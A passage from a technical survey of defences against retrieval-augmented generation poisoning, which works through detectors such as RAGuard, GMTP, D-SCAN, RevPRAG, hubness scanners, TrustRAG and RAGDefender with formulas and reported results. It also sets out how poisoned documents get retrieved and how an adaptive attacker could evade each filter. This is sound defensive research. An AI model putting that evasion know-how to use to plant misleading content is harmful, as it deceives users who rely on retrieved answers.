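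Cheng and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks. In the first, GPT-4 wrote the poisoned documents, and RAGuard missed 4.8% of them on Natural Questions. In the second, human annotators rewrote poisoned documents to resemble honest ones, and RAGuard missed 1.7%. On all three benchmarks, RAGuard caught the human-rewritten documents more often than the original PoisonedRAG documents, which is surprising if the annotators succeeded in making them look normal.

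Neither attack was a demanding test of RAGuard. The paper does not describe the attacker checking documents against RAGuard's rules before inserting them, although GPT-2 is free to download. It also does not state whether the rewritten documents still contained the question. If they did, the similarity test could still catch them, and RAGuard would probably do much worse against documents that omitted it.

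### GMTP: checking the tokens that match the question

RAGuard weights every token in half a document equally, but only a few tokens may have caused the document to be retrieved. GMTP (Gradient-based Masked Token Probability), introduced in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), checks only those tokens.

The first step is to calculate how strongly each token influences the document's similarity to the question. For a token with embedding *e*, the influence is the size of the gradient, which measures how fast the similarity changes when *e* changes slightly:

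influence = ‖∇ₑ sim(q, d)‖

GMTP keeps up to ten of the most influential tokens. It hides each one in turn and uses BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, to calculate the probability of the original token. The document's score is the average of the five lowest probabilities.

If those probabilities are 60%, 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% for an honest document, its score is 27%. If the last token were a rare surname with a probability near zero, the score would still be 26%. A filter that used only the lowest probability would remove the document because of that one name.

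The operator sets the threshold by scoring 1,000 documents known to be relevant to their questions and taking a tenth of their average score. On Natural Questions with DPR as the retriever, the average was 22.5%, so the threshold was 2.25%. In the PoisonedRAG tests, relevant clean documents scored 29% on average and poisoned ones 0.02%.

Kim and colleagues tested both DPR and Contriever on 200 questions from each of the usual three benchmarks, retrieving ten documents per question. Besides PoisonedRAG, they tried Phantom, whose documents make the generator refuse to answer when a question contains a trigger word, in this case "iPhone". The third attack, AdvDecoding, had the same aim but used a language model to choose natural-sounding tokens.

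A filter that removed any document with a GPT-2 perplexity above 200 caught at least 99.6% of the retrieved poisoned documents from the PoisonedRAG and Phantom attacks. Against the AdvDecoding attack, it caught 21% to 62% with DPR, and only 2% on MS MARCO with Contriever. GMTP, another defence, caught at least 96.7% in every combination of attack, retriever and benchmark. With Contriever on Natural Questions, GMTP reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 84.5% to 4.5%.

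The plain perplexity filter did far better in the GMTP tests than in the RAGuard study, where it missed about 41% of PoisonedRAG's documents on Natural Questions. Both studies used GPT-2 and gave the attacker access to the retriever. The threshold probably explains much of the gap. The amount of optimised text, which was 30 tokens per document in the GMTP tests, may also explain much of it. A miss rate for perplexity filtering is therefore hard to interpret without those details.

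GMTP's false-positive rate was between 2% and 5%, but this understates how much it harms the retrieval of legitimate documents. Even with no attack, it lowered nDCG@10 on MS MARCO with Contriever by 25%, from 0.515 to 0.386, whereas removing one document in twenty at random would lower it by about 5%. GMTP therefore seems to remove relevant documents more often than irrelevant ones, possibly because the tokens that match a question are often rare names or technical terms. The share of correct answers fell from 71.0% to 59.5% on MS MARCO and from 63.5% to 59.5% on Natural Questions.

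Kim and colleagues did not test an attacker who tuned documents against GMTP, but they varied the number of optimised tokens. The table shows the results for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions with DPR. The last column is the number of retrieved documents multiplied by the share that GMTP missed.

| Optimised tokens per document | Poisoned documents retrieved, out of 1,000 | Share GMTP removed | Poisoned documents left |
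|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 773 | 100% | 0 |
| 10 | 678 | 99.9% | about 1 |
| 5 | 571 | 96.3% | about 21 |
| 1 | 282 | 50.4% | about 140 |

Kim and colleagues emphasise that using fewer optimised tokens makes a document harder to retrieve. But the attacker benefits overall, because far more documents get past the filter. The rest of each document is fluent, false text already on the subject of the question.

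The paper acknowledges that GMTP may struggle with false information that contains no optimised text, a case it didn't test. As it notes, an attacker can't ensure that such documents are retrieved, but black-box PoisonedRAG filled 96% of the retrieval slots on Natural Questions without optimising against the retriever.

### D-SCAN: where the generator's attention goes

A fluent but false document may contain no unusual text, but it still has to influence the generator for the attack to work. A language model's *attention weights* measure how much it draws on each earlier token as it writes an answer. *When Context Bites* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents D-SCAN, which uses these weights to detect poisoned documents.

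D-SCAN first adds up all the attention that the tokens of the answer pay to a document and divides by the document's length, so that long documents don't score higher just for being long:

density(k) = (1/Lₖ) × Σₜ Σⱼ αₜⱼ

Here *t* runs over the tokens of the answer and *j* over the tokens of document *k*, which has length *L*ₖ. D-SCAN then converts the densities into shares *w* that add up to 1 and calculates their entropy, which is high when attention is spread evenly and low when it is concentrated:

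H = −Σ wₖ log wₖ

| Division of attention among five documents | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 20% on each | 1.61 |
| 40% on each of two, the rest shared equally | 1.27 |
| 80% on one, the rest shared equally | 0.78 |

With Llama-3.1-8B, Ren and colleagues found lower entropy when the retrieved documents included poisoned ones, a pattern they call *attention collapse*. The generator was also more confident, giving its poisoned answers higher token probabilities and varying less when it answered the same question ten times. A detector that looks for signs of uncertainty in the answer would therefore fail in the same kind of way as perplexity did with ADMIT.

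D-SCAN uses a linear classifier, trained on poisoned and clean examples, that combines entropy with other statistics about attention to documents and to individual tokens. For the tests, the researchers retrieved five Wikipedia documents per question and made a poisoned version of each set by replacing two documents with PoisonedRAG ones. The generator answered each question ten times.

| Benchmark | AUROC, ten answers | AUROC, one answer | AUROC of RevPRAG |
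|---|---|---|---|
| 2Wiki | 0.934 | 0.874 | 0.753 |
| HotpotQA | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.713 |
| Musique | 0.906 | 0.881 | 0.741 |

D-SCAN also detected attacks that had failed to change the answer, so it could alert an operator to a poisoned document before it does any harm. The paper reports only AUROC and F1, not false-positive rates. F1, which combines the share of poisoned sets caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.78 on HotpotQA. Half of the test sets were poisoned, so flagging every set would have scored 0.67.

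The choice of benchmarks probably helped. All three consist of questions that require facts from several documents, so the generator's attention is likely to be spread out when none of the documents is poisoned. For a question such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", one legitimate document may contain the answer while the other four are irrelevant. Attention should then concentrate on that document and look much like a collapse. This could happen often, because Zhang and colleagues found few relevant passages for most ordinary questions.

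Document length could also affect the results, because the density formula divides by it. If the poisoned and clean documents in the test data differ in length, they could be easier to tell apart.

### RevPRAG: classifying the generator's activations

*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) trains a classifier to find any differences in the generator's activations, rather than measuring a specific property such as concentrated attention. CEG-RAG does much the same with a cross-encoder's activations. RevPRAG records the activations in every layer at the last token of the input, just before the generator starts its answer.

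A neural network converts these activations into an embedding. During training, it receives three examples at a time: an anchor, another example of the same class, and one of the other class. The classes are "correct" and "poisoned". The loss, which training tries to reduce to zero, is:

loss = max(distance to same class − distance to other class + margin, 0)

With a margin of 1, the loss is 0.4 when the example from the same class is at a distance of 0.4 and the one from the other class is at 1.0. Training adjusts the network until the second distance exceeds the first by at least 1. To classify a new answer, RevPRAG finds the closest of 100 labelled examples and copies its label.

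Tan and colleagues collected 3,000 examples from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, half of them poisoned. They tested five generators, from GPT2-XL with 1.5 billion parameters to Llama2-13B. RevPRAG detected 97.0% to 99.9% of poisoned answers, with false-positive rates of 0.1% to 7.0%. It did almost as well on HotpotQA when only one of the five retrieved documents was poisoned. The check takes about 2 milliseconds per answer.

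These results are much better than the AUROC of 0.71 to 0.75 that Ren and colleagues measured for RevPRAG. The original data contained only "correct" examples, in which the generator received accurate text and answered correctly, and "poisoned" examples, in which it received poisoned text and gave the attacker's answer. The false-positive rate therefore doesn't cover ordinary mistakes or questions for which the retriever found nothing useful. Ren and colleagues also included failed attacks, in which the generator read poisoned documents but didn't give the attacker's answer. RevPRAG isn't designed to detect those, so the comparison put it at a disadvantage.

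How well RevPRAG works may also depend on the attacks used to train it. Tan and colleagues report detection rates of at least 96% for three ways of creating poisoned text, and suggest building new training sets as new attacks appear. These results don't show whether a classifier trained on one attack would recognise another. RevPRAG also flags only the answer and doesn't remove the document responsible, so the operator has to decide what to do next.

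### What an adaptive attacker has to change

The table lists the access each filter requires and the change an attacker would need to make. The last two columns are partly predictions, because the filters' developers tested few of these changes.

| Filter | Access the operator needs | What the attacker must change | Likely cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-document perplexity | Any language model that gives token probabilities | Write fluent text instead of optimised strings | Little or none |
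| RAGuard | The same, plus the retriever's similarity scores | Also avoid copying the question | Lower retrieval rank |
| GMTP | The retriever's parameters and a model such as BERT | Match the question with words that are predictable in context | Lower rank for optimised strings, probably little for fluent text |
| D-SCAN | The generator's attention weights | Keep attention spread across the documents | Perhaps less persuasive force, or more documents to insert |
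| RevPRAG | The generator's activations | Make the activations resemble those for an honest answer | Unknown |

Leaving out the question cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 97% to 69%. ADMIT starts each passage with a few related search queries instead of copying the claim it attacks. Wu and colleagues chose this approach partly because simple text matching can detect a copied claim. Without the queries, the share of poisoned passages that reached the top five fell from 95.7% to 82.4% on average across dense retrievers. An attacker can therefore avoid RAGuard's similarity test and still have most passages retrieved, though the attack succeeds less often.

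GMTP should be harder to evade with optimised strings. Even AdvDecoding, which favours natural wording, rarely produced documents that scored above 0.1%. But in a fluent document, the most influential tokens are likely to be ordinary words from the question. If the document uses them more than once, BERT can predict a hidden word from the other places where it appears. Repeating the question might therefore help a document pass GMTP, although it would make the document easier for RAGuard to catch. An operator could run both filters, but honest documents would then have to pass both.

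Evading D-SCAN may make an attack less persuasive. Ren and colleagues found that detection worked better on successful attacks than on all attacks, which suggests that concentrated attention is connected to an attack's success. An attacker might instead insert more documents. If all five retrieved documents are poisoned and equally influential, each gets 20% of the attention and the entropy returns to its maximum of 1.61. D-SCAN's other statistics might still reveal the attack, but the main experiments always used two poisoned documents and didn't include an attacker who knew about the detector.

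RevPRAG has the same weakness as CEG-RAG, since an attacker who knows the model could train a similar detector and test documents against it. An attacker without that knowledge would have to hope that documents which pass on one model also pass on another. Tan and colleagues accept that releasing their code may lead to adaptive attacks and propose adding internal and external information to the detector, but they report no tests of such attacks or of the proposed additions.

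D-SCAN and RevPRAG also limit the operator's choice of generator, because both require a model whose internal values are accessible. A company that uses a commercial model through an online service would have to rely on the provider to run the detector. Perplexity filtering and RAGuard work with any generator, but they are weakest against false documents that are fluent and don't copy the question.

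## Filtering documents by their position in the embedding space

The filters in the previous section run a language model over documents or monitor the generator. A filter that used only the embeddings would need less computation, because the operator has already computed them for the whole collection. It could check a document on arrival, before anyone asks a question, and it would work with any generator.

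A poisoned document has to lie close to its target question, but so do the best legitimate answers, so closeness alone can't tell them apart. Embedding filters therefore check for oddities in a document's position, such as an unusually long vector, an unusual direction or closeness to too many questions.

### Vector length

The length, or norm, of an embedding with *n* numbers is:

‖x‖ = √(x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)

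A norm test removes documents whose vectors are longer than those of nearly all legitimate documents. It suits the attack by Zhong and colleagues, which uses strings with long vectors.

Many systems normalise their embeddings by dividing each vector by its length. In the toy example from the first section, the poisoned document (2, 3, 6) becomes (0.29, 0.43, 0.86) and the honest document (4, 4, 2) becomes (0.67, 0.67, 0.33). Both have a length of 1, like every other document in the collection. Kumar and Sahaym (2026) note in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* that a norm test has no effect on normalised embeddings. Keeping the original vectors for the test would help little, because normalisation removes the attacker's reason to produce a long one.

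Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, found that a norm test worked on medical documents when the retriever was Contriever. But Contriever tends to give longer texts longer vectors, so the test may have been sorting documents by length rather than detecting poison. MedCPT, a retriever trained on biomedical text, did not show this pattern.

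### Distance from the centre of the collection

The centroid of a collection is the average of all its embeddings. A centroid test scores each document by how far its direction differs from that of the centroid *c*:

distance(x) = 1 − cos(x, c)

Filtering by position assumes that poisoned documents are unusual for the collection, which depends on the other documents in it. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton wrote poisoned documents about bypassing a login system, extracting data from databases and overriding a model's instructions. He compared several detectors on 96,561 Wikipedia articles and on the Security Stack Exchange posts. The table shows the best F1 score for three of the detectors.

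| Detector | Wikipedia | Security Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centroid | 0.182 | 0.014 |
| Rare words | 0.400 | 0.010 |
| Retrieved mainly for sensitive questions | 0.632 | 0.171 |

If a detector caught every poisoned document but nine out of ten of its alarms were false, its F1 would be 0.182. An F1 of 0.014 with the same recall would mean about 140 false alarms for each correct one. A text about bypassing a login would stand out among encyclopaedia articles but not among posts on a security forum.

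Thornton calls these results exploratory, and some of them conflict. At a setting that gave 68 false alarms on the forum, the rare-word detector reportedly caught two thirds of the poisoned documents. That would give an F1 of at least 0.05, but the detector's best F1 is listed as 0.010. The gap between the two collections is still plausible, and an operator with a technical collection shouldn't rely on a detector tested only on Wikipedia.

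Even on Wikipedia, the centroid test mainly detects unusual subjects. A false page about OpenAI's chief executive would be about as far from the centroid as the accurate pages about OpenAI.

### Mahalanobis distance

The centroid test treats all directions alike, although embeddings usually vary much more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. Its squared form is:

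s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the average of a set of clean embeddings. Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number in an embedding varies and how much each pair of numbers varies together.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. Both average 0 and have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so when one is high the other usually is too. The formula becomes:

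s(x₁, x₂) = (x₁² − 1.8x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.19

| Document | Ordinary distance from the centre | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|
| A, at (2, 2) | 2.83 | 4.2 |
| B, at (2, −2) | 2.83 | 80 |

Ordinary distance can't separate the two documents. The Mahalanobis score is 19 times higher for B because B combines a high number with a low one, which clean documents almost never do.

Real embeddings make Σ hard to estimate. With 768 numbers per document, it contains 295,296 distinct variances and covariances, and it has no inverse if there are fewer clean documents than dimensions. Xian and colleagues therefore blend the measured covariance matrix *S* with a simpler one that treats all directions alike:

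Σ_β = (1 − β)S + β × (average variance) × I

*I* is the identity matrix, and β lies between 0 and 1. In the two-number example, a β of 0.5 changes A's score to 5.5 and B's to 14.5. The calculation is more stable, but B stands out much less.

Xian and colleagues tested the method on documents made by adding unrelated text, such as fake patient data, to a medical question. Between 58% and 100% of these documents reached the top two results, depending on the collection, the retriever, the questions and the added text. The researchers' explanation is that the combined document's embedding is roughly *q* + *v*, where *q* is the question's embedding and *v*, the shift caused by the unrelated text, is perpendicular to *q*. The document's dot product with the question is then *q* · *q* + *q* · *v*, which is still about *q* · *q*.

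Honest documents were much further from the question. With Contriever, the average angle between a question and its five nearest honest documents was about 70 degrees. The poisoned documents therefore stood out partly because they were so close to the question. With a threshold at the 95th percentile of the clean scores, the Mahalanobis test caught nearly all of them in almost every setting, and over 95% of PoisonedRAG's documents.

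All the medical documents in these tests contained the target question or a paraphrase of it. A document written to rank just high enough to be retrieved would be less conspicuous. The operator also needs clean documents for the questions they want to protect. By design, about 5% of clean documents similar to these would fail the test, and clean documents on other subjects might fail more often.

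An operator can instead calculate μ and Σ from the documents retrieved for one question, so that each document is compared with others on the same subject. But fifty documents are too few to estimate a reliable covariance matrix in 768 dimensions, so the result would depend heavily on the correction.

Xian and three other researchers also proposed Directional Relative Shift (DRS), which measures movement along the directions in which clean embeddings vary least. In the two-number example, that direction is the diagonal through (1, −1). Along it, B is far from the centre, while A is at the centre. In an independent comparison by Kumar and Sahaym, DRS missed 70% to 85% of PoisonedRAG documents across four collections. Their first attempt to fit DRS contained errors, including the use of only 199 clean documents for 384 dimensions, and it removed 94.5% of the clean medical documents. After they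 corrected the fit, DRS removed 3.5%.

### Poisoned and honest documents in the same place

Kim and colleagues, who developed GMTP, plotted the five most relevant clean and poisoned documents for each of 100 questions and found that the poisoned ones often lay close to the questions. They warn that a filter using only embeddings could flag relevant clean documents as poisoned.

Chang and colleagues measured an average retrieval threshold of 0.75 for successful attacks, which corresponds to an angle of 41 degrees from the question. To be retrieved, the poisoned document and the five honest ones all have to lie within about that angle. Two documents on opposite sides of the question could still be more than 80 degrees apart, so a filter can find large differences in their positions. But these differences mostly reflect subject and wording, not whether a document is true.

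*RAGSentinel* (2026) describes a way to reduce the influence of the shared subject. The system adds each retrieved document to the question and records how this shifts the internal values of an encoder. It then removes the part of the shift due to the topic and looks for documents whose remaining shift is far from the rest. For the question "what group sang stairway to heaven?", the remaining shifts of two poisoned documents were far from those of eight unpoisoned ones. The method assumes that most of the retrieved documents are unpoisoned, so it has the same weakness as GRADA.

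### Documents close to too many questions

A hub is a document that appears in the results for unusually many queries. Some harmless documents are hubs by accident, because a few points in a space with hundreds of dimensions end up close to many others. An attacker can also create a hub, as Zhong and colleagues did with their optimised strings.

A scanner can find hubs by running a large sample of queries and calculating each document's hub rate:

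h(d) = (number of queries with d in the top k) / (number of queries)

In its simplest form, the suspicion score compares this rate with the median:

z(d) = (h(d) − median) / MAD

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the hub rates from their median. Suppose five documents have hub rates of 2%, 3%, 3%, 4% and 40%. The median is 3 and the MAD is 1, so the last document scores 37. If the scanner had used the mean and standard deviation, that document would have inflated both and scored only 2.

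In *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026) describe an open-source scanner they built around this idea. The scanner gives extra weight to high positions in the results and checks whether the queries that retrieve a document come from many unrelated subjects. They tested it on two image collections and one collection of financial texts, each with about 5,000 items, after planting ten hubs in each image collection and five among the texts. In each image collection, the ten highest-scoring items included nine of the ten hubs, and the top twenty included all ten. Among the financial texts, the five highest-scoring items were the five hubs.

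The team then scanned one million MS MARCO passages with no planted hubs to see how many false alarms an operator should expect. The 99th percentile of the scores was 2.3 and the 99.9th was 5.0. An operator reviewing the top 0.1% would have to check 1,000 passages, all of which scored below 10. Hubs in the small collections had scored 13 to 17, so Habler and colleagues suggest investigating anything above 10.

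That threshold is less secure than it looks, because the clean and poisoned scores come from collections of very different sizes. The standard scan runs 10,000 queries and keeps 20 results for each, giving 200,000 results. In a collection of 5,000 items, the average item appears 40 times. In a collection of one million, at least 800,000 passages never appear, so the median and the MAD of the basic hub rate are both zero and the simple formula above no longer works. A hub that appeared for a third of all queries would probably still be obvious among a million passages, but we can't tell from this test what score it would get.

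### Attacks on one subject or one question

Hubs aimed at a single subject are harder to find. Habler and colleagues planted ten such hubs alongside 15 harmless hubs that appeared for all kinds of queries. When the scanner could flag only ten items, it found none of the planted hubs. The AUROC was 0.995, but in a collection of 5,000 that still allows about 25 legitimate items to rank above a typical poisoned item. When the researchers used only queries on the targeted subject, the scanner found all ten. An operator who doesn't know which subject is under attack would have to scan each subject separately.

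A document aimed at one question is even harder to detect. PoisonedRAG's documents need to appear only for the target question and perhaps a few rewordings of it, so they may have lower hub rates than many honest documents. The scanner's queries in these tests came from random documents and the centres of document clusters, so the target question may not have been among them. Habler and colleagues acknowledge that attacks with low hub rates may escape detection, and they leave tests against adaptive attackers to future work. An attacker could adapt by replacing a single hub with many documents that each cover a narrow subject.

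Thornton tried the opposite approach in the last row of his table, looking for documents that appear mainly for sensitive questions:

score = (retrievals for sensitive questions) / (retrievals for sensitive questions + retrievals for harmless ones)

A document retrieved only for sensitive questions scores 1. With the threshold set to give one false alarm per 10,000 documents, this test caught two thirds of the poisoned documents on Wikipedia but only a sixth on the security forum. The Wikipedia result is surprising because the poisoned documents there also appeared for most of the harmless questions, which should have kept their scores well below 1. The operator also has to decide in advance which questions are sensitive, and a legitimate document that deals only with a sensitive subject would score 1.

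### Splitting and masking documents

An operator can also test whether a document stays close to a question in the embedding space when part of its text is removed. A legitimate document usually does, whereas one that ranks highly because of a short string may not. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) proposes two defences based on this difference.

RAGPart splits every document into fragments, embeds each fragment and averages the embeddings in different combinations. Five fragments taken three at a time give ten combinations. The retriever searches each set of averaged embeddings, and the documents that appear most often across the ten searches go to the generator.

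Suppose every fragment of an honest document has a dot product of 5 with the question. An irrelevant document has five fragments, one of which contains an optimised string and scores 12, while the other four score 1. A combination of three fragments that includes the string averages (12 + 1 + 1)/3 = 4.7, which is below the honest document's 5. If two fragments contain strings, a combination with both averages 8.3, but only three of the ten possible combinations include both. If three fragments contain strings, seven combinations include at least two of them, so the poisoned document ranks above the honest one in most searches.

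Pathmanathan and colleagues turn this reasoning into a condition. With *N* fragments taken *k* at a time, of which *p* are poisoned, fewer than half of the combinations should contain two or more poisoned fragments:

C(N, k) − C(N − p, k) − p × C(N − p, k − 1) < ½ × C(N, k)

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* fragments from *N*. If two of five fragments are poisoned and fragments are taken three at a time, the left side is 10 − 1 − 6 = 3 and the right side is 5, so the condition holds. The condition assumes that one poisoned fragment can't dominate an average.

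After retrieval, RAGMask hides one short segment of a document at a time and embeds the document again. If this lowers the document's similarity to the question by at least a set amount δ, RAGMask removes the segment. It then ranks the documents again using the remaining text. For example, if δ is 0.1 and hiding a segment lowers the similarity from 0.90 to 0.55, RAGMask removes that segment and the document drops down the ranking. GMTP also examines the most influential tokens, but it checks whether they are predictable, whereas RAGMask checks how much the document's rank depends on them.

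Pathmanathan and colleagues tested RAGPart and RAGMask with four retrievers on Natural Questions and FiQA. They altered irrelevant documents in four ways to get them retrieved. Two attacks used optimised tokens, one added the question, and one had a language model paraphrase the document. Both defences reduced the retrieval of poisoned documents under all four attacks. RAGPart reduced it slightly more, but RAGMask was better at keeping relevant honest documents in the results.

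A perplexity filter couldn't have caught the two readable attacks. On Natural Questions, the unaltered documents had an average perplexity of 143, compared with 119 after adding the question and 74 after paraphrasing. But both new defences take more computation than a simple norm or centroid test. With ten combinations per document, RAGPart would need about 27 million embeddings for the 2.7 million passages in Natural Questions. If RAGMask checked ten documents of 200 tokens in segments of five, it would need 400 extra embeddings for each question.

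The tests also favoured these defences, because the documents were irrelevant apart from the attacker's changes. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that neither defence can stop a document that states Berlin is the capital of France. Every fragment of such a document can be about the French capital, and hiding the words "capital of France" would lower an accurate document's similarity just as much. They argue that no defence at the retrieval stage can detect this kind of poison, because retrievers learn which texts are similar in meaning, not what a generator will do with them.

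## Removing clusters of similar documents

GRADA and ReliabilityRAG favour documents that agree with one another, so an attacker can defeat them by inserting several documents that do. Most of the filters in this section instead look for retrieved documents that are suspiciously similar and delete the whole group.

### The redundancy assumption

These filters assume that several poisoned documents supporting one answer are more alike than legitimate documents on the same subject. PoisonedRAG's documents fit this assumption well. The attacker usually inserts five per question, a single language model writes them all from the same prompt, and each states the same false answer. Legitimate documents about OpenAI's leadership might include a news report, a company history and an interview, which have different authors and purposes.

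Aiming at the same question also pushes poisoned documents together, though less than one might expect. If two documents each have a cosine similarity of *c* to the question, their similarity to each other is at least:

2c² − 1

That minimum is 0.81 when *c* is 0.95, but only 0.13 when *c* is 0.75, the average threshold for reaching the top five in Chang and colleagues' successful attacks. Documents that nearly copy the question must therefore be close together, while those that only just qualify for retrieval can differ widely.

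*GuardRAG* (October 2026) reports the most detailed measurements, covering three attacks and three benchmarks, with 100 questions for each combination. In 896 of the 900 cases, the poisoned documents were closer to one another on average than to the honest ones. In 862 cases, a clustering algorithm put all the retrieved poisoned documents into one cluster. The white-box version of PoisonedRAG on MS MARCO accounted for all four exceptions to the first result and 18 of the 38 to the second.

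The figure of 896 is weaker evidence than it seems, because legitimate documents often pass the same test. The table shows average distances between normalised embeddings for black-box PoisonedRAG. A distance of 0 means the embeddings are identical.

| Benchmark | Between poisoned documents | Between honest documents | Between poisoned and honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
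| HotpotQA | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| MS MARCO | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

On the first two benchmarks, honest documents were also closer to one another than to the poisoned ones. Poisoned documents were only a little over half as far apart as honest ones, which is better evidence for the redundancy assumption. But none of the three attacks tried to make its documents differ from one another.

### TrustRAG's two clusters

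*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference in the first of its two stages. It embeds the retrieved documents and sorts them into two groups with k-means. K-means starts with two provisional centres, assigns each document to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its documents, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

Suppose the retriever returns ten documents for "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", five of them honest and five naming Tim Cook. Any two poisoned documents have a cosine similarity of 0.93, any two honest ones 0.77, and a poisoned and an honest one 0.74. These numbers are invented but roughly match the distances for Natural Questions in the table. If k-means has put the poisoned documents in one group and the honest ones in the other, the squared distances are:

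| | To the centre of the poisoned group | To the centre of the honest group |
|---|---|---|
| Each poisoned document | 0.056 | 0.336 |
| Each honest document | 0.464 | 0.184 |

Every document is nearer to the centre of its own group, so k-means stops there.

TrustRAG then has to decide whether either group is suspicious. It uses a threshold of 0.85 for cosine similarity, which the poisoned group exceeds and the honest group doesn't. It also measures how much the wording overlaps, using ROUGE-L. This score depends on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come in between:

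ROUGE-L = 2 × (words in the shared sequence) / (words in both texts)

"Tim Cook is the chief executive of OpenAI" has eight words and "Tim Cook, chief executive of OpenAI" has six. They share six words in the same order, so the score is 12/14, or 0.86. Longer passages usually overlap much less, and the threshold is 0.25. The paper doesn't state how the two thresholds combine, but its discussion implies that a group must exceed both. The five poisoned documents would exceed both, so TrustRAG deletes them and keeps the clean ones.

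The wording check is necessary because k-means always returns two groups, even when no document is poisoned. Without the check, the first stage deleted 47% of the documents retrieved for Natural Questions when there was no attack. With it, the false-positive rate was 15% on Natural Questions, 18% on HotpotQA and 29% on MS MARCO. These rates are high for a filter that would run on every question.

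### TrustRAG's second stage

In the second stage, the generator writes a short passage answering the question from memory. It compares this passage with the remaining documents, combines the consistent information, and discards conflicting or irrelevant documents. It then answers using whichever it rates as more reliable, its own knowledge or the retrieved information. With Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, the whole process took about 0.2 seconds per question, roughly twice as long as ordinary RAG.

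The table shows results for that model and benchmark, with five retrieved documents.

| Poisoned documents inserted | Attack success, undefended | After the first stage | After both stages | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | | 71% | 82% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% | 26% | 82% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% | 4% | 83% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% | 3% | 84% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% | 2% | 85% |
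| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% | 2% | 83% |

The first stage works well against two or more poisoned documents. But accuracy stays above 80% even when the attacker inserts enough documents to fill every retrieval slot, so many of the correct answers must come from the generator's memory. Llama-3.1-8B answered 70% of these questions correctly with no documents.

The comparison is worse for Mistral-Nemo, a model with 12 billion parameters. It scored 70% on Natural Questions without retrieval, 69% with TrustRAG and no attack, and 63% to 67% with TrustRAG under attack. An operator could have matched that accuracy and made poisoning impossible by switching retrieval off. Retrieval helped more on HotpotQA, where the same model scored 57% without retrieval and 78% with TrustRAG.

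The questions in these benchmarks cover facts that a model may well have learned in training. For questions about private files or recent news, the operator has to rely mainly on the clustering stage.

### RAGDefender: estimating the number first

RAGDefender avoids the language model altogether. Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, a different team from the one behind GMTP, designed it to estimate how many documents are poisoned and then remove that many. For questions that one document can answer, it works as follows:

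1. It divides the retrieved documents into two clusters with hierarchical clustering, which starts with every document alone and repeatedly merges the two closest groups.
2. It picks the five most important words using TF-IDF, a score that favours words that are frequent in a document but rare across the set.
3. It counts the documents that contain at least three of those words. If no more than half do, the estimate *N* is the size of the smaller cluster. Otherwise *N* is the size of the larger one.
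4. It finds the N(N − 1)/2 most similar pairs of documents. Each document's score is the sum of the squared similarities of the pairs it belongs to, and the *N* documents with the highest scores are removed.

In the example with ten documents, both clusters contain five, so *N* is five and there are ten pairs to find, all made up of poisoned documents. Each poisoned document belongs to four of these pairs and scores 4 × 0.93² = 3.46, while the other five documents score 0, so RAGDefender removes the five poisoned documents.

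The word count can wrongly indicate that the poisoned documents are the majority, because honest documents about the same question also share words. Suppose there are three poisoned documents and seven honest ones, and the top words are "OpenAI", "chief", "executive", "Tim" and "Cook". An honest document that contains the first three words counts towards the total. If all seven do, RAGDefender estimates seven poisoned documents instead of three and looks for the 21 most similar pairs. With the same similarities as before, these are the three pairs of poisoned documents and 18 pairs of honest ones. Each poisoned document belongs to only two pairs and scores 2 × 0.93² = 1.73, while every honest one belongs to at least three and scores 1.78 or more. RAGDefender therefore removes all seven honest documents and keeps the three poisoned ones.

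The tests made this mistake unlikely because each question in Natural Questions and MS MARCO came with one correct passage and several that were only loosely related to it. On MS MARCO, the average similarity was 0.976 between poisoned documents and 0.309 between honest ones.

Under these conditions, RAGDefender cut the attack success rate on Natural Questions from 89% to 2%, with 20 poisoned and five honest documents per question and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the generator. It detected 94% of the poisoned documents and estimated, on average, that there were 21.4. Since it removes as many documents as it estimates, these figures imply that it deleted about 19 poisoned documents and 2.6 of the five honest ones. Losing half the honest documents did little harm because four of the five were irrelevant. Results varied between RAG designs. With 30 poisoned documents per question, the attack success rate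 against BlendedRAG fell only from 89% to 62% on Natural Questions and from 87% to 78% on MS MARCO.

For questions that need several documents, such as those in HotpotQA, RAGDefender estimates the number of poisoned documents differently. It calculates each document's mean and median similarity to the others, then counts the documents for which both values are above those for the whole set. No more than half of any set can be above its median, so this version can never flag more than half the documents. If eight out of ten are poisoned, at least three will reach the generator.

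### GuardRAG: retrieving more before deleting

TrustRAG and RAGDefender start from two clusters, whether or not the documents form two natural groups. GuardRAG lets the distances between documents decide. It has four steps:

1. It retrieves ten documents instead of five. If two have a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, it treats them as duplicates and keeps the higher-ranked one.
2. It measures the distance from each document to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances, and sets a threshold in the middle of the largest gap.
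3. It merges the closest groups of documents until the average distance between any two groups is above the threshold.
4. It scores every cluster of three or more documents and deletes the one with the highest score.

The score is:

suspicion = relevance × log(size + 1) / spread

Relevance is the similarity between the cluster's centre and the question, and spread is the average distance of its documents from that centre. A large, tight cluster close to the question gets the highest score.

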